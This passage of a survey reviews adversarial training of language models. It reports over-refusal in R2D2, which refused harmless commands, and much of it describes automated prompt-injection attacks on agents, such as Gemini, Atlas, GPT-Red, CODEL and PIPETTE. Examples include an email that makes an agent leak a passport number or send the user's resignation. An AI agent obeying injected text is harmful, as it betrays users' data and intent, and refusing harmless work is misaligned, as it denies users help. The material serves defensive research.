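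The combined training had a practical benefit for reward models. A language model that learns from a reward model's scores may find answers that score well without being good, which in effect makes it an attacker. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B separately with an ordinary reward model and a robust one. An AI judge preferred the answers from training with the robust reward model 46% of the time and those from training with the ordinary one 40–43% of the time, and the rest were ties. Training with the robust reward model also kept the language model closer to its starting point.

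### Over-refusal

Models that learn to refuse harmful requests often start refusing harmless ones. The rerankers could not develop this problem because they only assign scores, and they became slightly better at their task. Mazeika and colleagues used MT-Bench, a test of conversation, to check whether R2D2 had become less useful. It scored 6.0, while a comparable model scored 6.5, and they concluded that R2D2 had preserved general performance.

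Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused the request "Tell me a story". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had learned to refuse commands. It answered the polite version, "Could you please tell me a story?", and for the same reason it also answered harmful requests worded that way.

Common tests had missed the problem partly because they leave out the chat template, the markers that show a model where a user's message begins and ends. Safety tests include the template, so R2D2 refused requests in those tests but looked useful in the common ones. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless commands, gave them to the models with the template and checked the answers by hand. In later tests by Dékány and colleagues, R2D2 answered 30% of these commands and CAT answered 97.5%. On XSTest, however, CAT answered only about half.

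One version of WARDEN reduced Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate from 6.25% to zero, but the share of the same 40 commands that the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. With another version, which recalculates the weighting at every step, the model still answered all 40 and the attack success rate was 4.5%.

Fu and Wang measured usefulness more broadly by having an AI judge compare each model's answers with those of an older model. Mistral-7B won 91.0% of these comparisons before CAT and 15.8% after. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell only from 91.1% to 77.1%. These figures reflect all losses in quality, so they don't show how much of the decline came from refusals.

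Scores on the same test are hard to compare across studies. The undefended Llama3-8B answered 98% of XSTest's harmless requests according to Dékány and colleagues but 66% according to Hu and colleagues. In Hu and colleagues' study, DAT and CAT both answered 46.4%, so DAT's extra robustness did not come from refusing more often than CAT. Both refused many more harmless requests than the undefended model.

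Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness. When Hu and colleagues put more weight on preserving the original model's behaviour, DAT answered nearly as many harmless requests as the undefended model and was still about as robust to natural prompts as earlier methods. Dékány and colleagues adjusted the balance without retraining, because MixAT stores its changes in a separate set of weights that can be scaled up or down. At 50–100% of full strength, the model kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, but above that it began to refuse far too many requests.

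## Trained attackers for AI agents

The person attacking a chatbot is usually its user. An AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools, can also be attacked by strangers through the text its tools return, because that text becomes part of the model's input. Developers now train other language models to search for text that hijacks their agents, then train the agents to resist the attacks they find.

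### What the attacker controls

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that current models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the data they should only read. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it can therefore try to give the agent orders. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page as places where such text can appear, and calls this attack surface "effectively unbounded".

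Let $x$ be the record of an agent's work on a task: the user's request, the agent's actions and the results its tools return. The attacker can usually insert text into some of those results but can't change the request, the developer's instructions or the model's weights. These limits are clear, but they barely restrict the text itself, so the manipulation set $U(x)$ contains a different record for nearly every text the attacker could write. An early injection can also change which tools the agent uses next and what it reads later.

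He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that the agent has to ignore an injected instruction and still use the genuine data around it. If it simply stopped when something looked suspicious, anyone could block its work with one odd email.

The attacker has a handicap too, because the text often has to be written before the attacker knows what the user will ask. Let $s(z,x)$ be 1 if the text $z$ hijacks the agent during task $x$, and 0 otherwise. Then

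$$\max_z\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(z,x)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_z s(z,x)\big]$$

The right side is the robust risk, if hijacking is the only error that counts. The left side is the highest success rate an attacker can reach with a single text used on every task. If one text works on half of all tasks and another works on the other half, the robust risk is 100% but each text succeeds only 50% of the time. Shi and colleagues measured success with a single text because an attacker can easily aim it at many users at once. An attacker who knows the victim's habits, or who sends several emails, can do better.

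### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind invented conversations in which a user had revealed a passport number, a social security number or a password reset code. An attack succeeded only if the agent used a tool to send that secret to the attacker. They ran three automated searches against Gemini 2.0 without defences. In every scenario, at least one search found an attack text that worked on more than 70% of held-out conversations, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to find.

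They then used the searches to prepare training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. They generated varied conversations involving many tools, topics and kinds of secret.
2. They ran the searches on these conversations and had a language model expand the successful attacks into many thousands of new ones.
3. For each attack, they obtained a good response by adding a warning to the prompt. They kept the response only if it carried out the user's request and ignored the injection.
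4. They trained Gemini to give these responses, and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

To see whether the training carried over to new tools, they included email in the training data and reserved the calendar for testing. They also used separate conversations and secrets for training and testing.

On 1,799 prompts involving five reserved tools, attacks optimised for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then reran the searches directly against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best text from each search obtained a passport number.

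| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Beam search, which relies on strings of random tokens, almost stopped working, but TAP and actor-critic, which write ordinary sentences, remained dangerous. TAP needed about 2,200 queries to find the text that succeeded 94.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without these new searches, which agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found for defences trained on fixed attacks.

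The table doesn't show whether the calendar's absence from training explains the 94.6%. The actor-critic search's success rate fell more on the calendar than on email. Gemini 2.5 also differed from its predecessor in ways other than adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater general ability made the fluent attacks more effective, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

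The same three searches produced the training attacks and the test attacks, so the study did not measure robustness to attacks from an unforeseen kind of search. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that adversarial training protects against known attacks and may also protect against unknown ones, but to an "unquantifiable" degree. Their tests also covered only text, and only attacks that needed one extra tool call.

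Even within these limits, the searches missed some attacks. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0. They compared attacks found by searching directly against the defended model with attacks found on the undefended model and reused. The reused attacks did better in 8 of the 24 comparisons, which suggests that the direct search had got stuck.

The training did not noticeably reduce Gemini's usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers.

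### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

By December 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on web pages for the user. Before submitting an attack, the attacker can send drafts to a simulator, which shows the agent's likely reasoning and actions. The attacker then uses this feedback to revise the draft.

OpenAI's own attacker can read the agent's full reasoning and see why a draft attack failed. Outsiders see only what the agent did, because OpenAI doesn't show them the full reasoning. Defenders of image classifiers never had this advantage over a fully informed attacker. OpenAI hopes that access to the reasoning, knowledge of its own defences and its computing power will let it find attacks before criminals do.

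The attacker found methods that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. Some steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an automatic out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in an email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, giving priority to attacks that still work. OpenAI also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and can imitate attacks it sees in real use. Like continual adaptive robustness, this approach relies on fast updates, but it aims to make many of them before anyone is harmed.

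OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer it made Atlas. The company does not expect anyone to ever fully solve prompt injection, and compares it to scams aimed at people.

### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's later attacker is much larger. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how they trained it with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account for the public, gives some further results. The attacker and a group of defenders learn together:

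1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak a password.
2. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider could not reach.
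4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the task.
5. The program updates both models.

Steps 1 and 3 contain the threat model. GPT-Red normally controls a single tool result or a few unimportant files, so a low success rate is weak evidence that an agent would resist an attacker who controls several sources at once.

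Using a group of defenders with different weaknesses keeps the attacks varied, because the attacker benefits from studying each one. When Wallace and colleagues used a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In an experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

To measure GPT-Red's strength, OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a 2025 prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Repeated trials explain part of this lead. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could test drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues say that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run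 vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results vary widely with the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in a chat message to override the developer's instructions | 0.05% succeeded |
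| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human contestants' attacks from 2025 | None succeeded |
| Successful attacks and scenarios withheld from training | The model resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |

The last row is the hardest test. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and held out the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each area of use and excluded agentic coding from training. Label errors keep any model from a perfect score, but many of these attacks probably did succeed. The 0.05% therefore applies to one kind of attack and doesn't measure the overall chance of hijacking the model.

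None of these results comes from an attacker trained afresh against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adjust its drafts during the tests, but it had learned its skills on earlier models. The human contestants had also written their attacks for older models. A newly trained attacker might find weaknesses that these tests missed, since in Go a separately trained attacker beat a defender that had just completed nine rounds of training. GPT-Red had also practiced less with images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

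However, the tests left out the monitoring and other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the attacks look more successful than they would be in practice. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests.

### Smaller models that learn together

Two academic groups have published similar methods with more detailed tests. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) first showed how narrow existing defences were. They rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks so that the harmful request looked like a normal part of the work and took effect several steps later. They kept the attacker's goal, the required tool and the injection point the same. The attacks' success rate rose from 6% to 21% against Meta-SecAlign, which relies on training, and from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, a separate model that checks the agent's steps.

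CODEL alternates between searching for attacks that still fool the current agent and training the agent on them. The search favours attacks that the agent is slow to notice. At each step, the agent gains 2 points for refusing an injection and loses 8 for obeying it. It also gains 1.2 for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. An agent that refuses and continues the task therefore gains 3.2 points, while one that refuses and gives up loses 0.5. When Yang and colleagues removed the points for progress, the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 83% to 49%.

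They also compared CODEL with training on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The agent learned to resist nearly all of the fixed attacks within three rounds, after which more training on them could improve it little. On the main test, attacks hijacked that agent in 9.7% of cases, the CODEL agent in 4.2%, and the agent without any training in 36.4%.

The CODEL agent was less robust when other researchers' programs adapted their attacks to each defence. These attacks succeeded against it 8.1% of the time in one collection and 12.4% in another, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against Meta-SecAlign. Both collections build on AgentDojo, where CODEL had trained, so they tested new attacks in a familiar setting.

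In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model in two main stages. First, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other and saved earlier versions of both. The old attackers kept the defender from forgetting what it had learned. Then stronger models carried out tasks while the saved attackers tried to hijack them, and the defender learned to imitate the runs that were safe and successful.

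| Attack success rate | Untrained | After learning together | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoER's own adaptive attacker | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| AgentLAB, with attacks by GPT-5.4 | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

The imitation stage almost eliminated successful attacks by CoER's own attacker, but it hardly changed the result on AgentLAB, an outside test. Much of the final improvement was therefore specific to the attackers used in training. Imitation did raise the share of AgentLAB tasks that the defender finished safely, from 70% to 77%.

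After training, the CoER team froze the defender and kept training an attacker against it, a check that is missing for GPT-5.6. The attacker never succeeded in more than 0.6% of the cases where it had a chance to act. However, it had started from one of CoER's own attackers and shared a base model with the defender. The team acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find other weaknesses, and AgentLAB suggests that it would.

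Attackers also succeeded more often when they had more attempts. With one attempt per case, a saved attacker hijacked the CoER agent in 0.25% of cases. With eight attempts, which a stranger could easily make by email, shared among four saved attackers, at least one succeeded in 5% of cases.

### Variety and number of attacks

These results suggest that a defender should seek variety in attacks as well as number. He and colleagues tested this by comparing RL-Hammer and PISmith, two tools that use reinforcement learning to find attacks. Each tool attacked two small models on 560 training cases. The researchers then trained the models on the successful attacks, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of safe behaviour. They tested the trained models on 40 new cases from AgentDojo, using three attacks that were absent from training. The last two columns show the highest success rate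 among those three attacks.

| Model and tool | Attacks collected | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

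PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but training on its attacks produced the less robust agent in three of the four comparisons. He and colleagues think the extra attacks were mostly rewordings of old ideas. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it can be rewarded for repeating the trick on other tasks. Both tools include incentives for variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing. Training on thousands of versions of one trick may teach the agent to resist only that trick. *AutoPI* (2026) describes the same danger for defenders whose training attacks rely on a few techniques.

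PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own tool, rewards new ideas. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the tool builds a dictionary of these strategies. If $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, and $E$ is how fully the dictionary explains the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, the extra reward is

$$r=s\,(1-E)$$

An attack that fails earns nothing, even if the idea is new. A successful attack earns 0.25 if known strategies explain three quarters of it, and 0.75 if they explain a quarter.

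He and colleagues used the same kind of score to check their explanation. They built dictionaries from each tool's attacks on Qwen3-4B and measured how well the dictionaries explained a set of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

The evidence is suggestive, but the sample is small. With 40 cases, 47.5% and 27.5% correspond to 19 and 11 hijackings. Two equally robust models would differ by at least that much roughly one time in ten. In the other three comparisons between RL-Hammer and PISmith, the results differ by only one or two cases, and one of them favours PISmith. The results for PIPETTE are more consistent, but it also collected the most attacks, so they don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

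Training on attacks can also make an agent give up on ordinary work. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training and only 15% after imitation training with RL-Hammer's attacks. A single reward at the end of a task does not show the model which of its words caused a failure. PIPETTE's full training method therefore scores each token $y$ by comparing two hints that the model will not have in real use:

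$$r(y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{p(y\mid\text{told to obey it})}$$

A token with a probability of 0.4 under the first hint and 0.1 under the second scores $\ln 4$, about 1.4, so training makes it more likely. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

The full method also held up fairly well against searches that adapt to the agent. On Qwen3.6-27B, the stronger of two searches hijacked the original agent in 70% of the 40 cases, an agent with a competing defence in 30% and the PIPETTE agent in 5%. But both searches relied on small language models to write and judge the attacks, so a better-equipped attacker might succeed more often.

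### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A developer can also restrict the agent's actions. If an agent has no tool for sending money, no email can make it send any, even an email nobody foresaw. The developer has to list the actions that could cause harm, but that list is usually much shorter than the list of texts that could trigger them.

OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require access, or to log in only to the sites it needs. The agent asks for confirmation before consequential actions such as buying something or sending an email, which helps only if the user reads the request. OpenAI also recommends narrow requests, because a broad instruction, such as to read the inbox and do whatever is necessary, gives hidden text more room to influence the agent. All of these precautions make the agent less convenient. For example, a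 logged-out agent can't answer the user's email.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, builds such a limit into the agent. One model writes a plan using only the user's request, and another, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content. Injected text can't add a step to the existing plan, but it can still supply false information to the steps in it. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences of this kind, which suit only some tasks.

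He and colleagues measured how much CaMeL and other defences reduce the usefulness of a Qwen3-4B agent. The table gives averages for five fixed attacks on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Attacks succeed | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON (second run) | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
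| CaMeL (separate plan) | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

PIPETTE looks best on every measure, but these attacks did not adapt to the defences. The search by Nasr and colleagues beat PIGuard and MELON most of the time on another model. PIPETTE's protection depends on what the model has learned, while CaMeL's comes mainly from the order in which the system works and so doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

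Developers can combine both kinds of protection. Shi and colleagues tried adding a warning after the untrusted content, telling the model not to reveal private information. The warning names the harm to prevent, not the form of the attack, but unlike a missing tool it works only if the model obeys it. They tested it in the calendar scenario with TAP, the search that had done best against Gemini 2.5:

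| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Warning alone, Gemini 2.0 | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training alone, Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% |
| Both, Gemini 2.5 | 6.2% |

Most of the protection came from the warning. It also prevents some legitimate uses, such as giving a passport number to an airline when the user wants that. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their simple tests too well and may fail when an attack involves several tool calls. They recommend protections at every level, from the model to the system around it, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to defeat the others.
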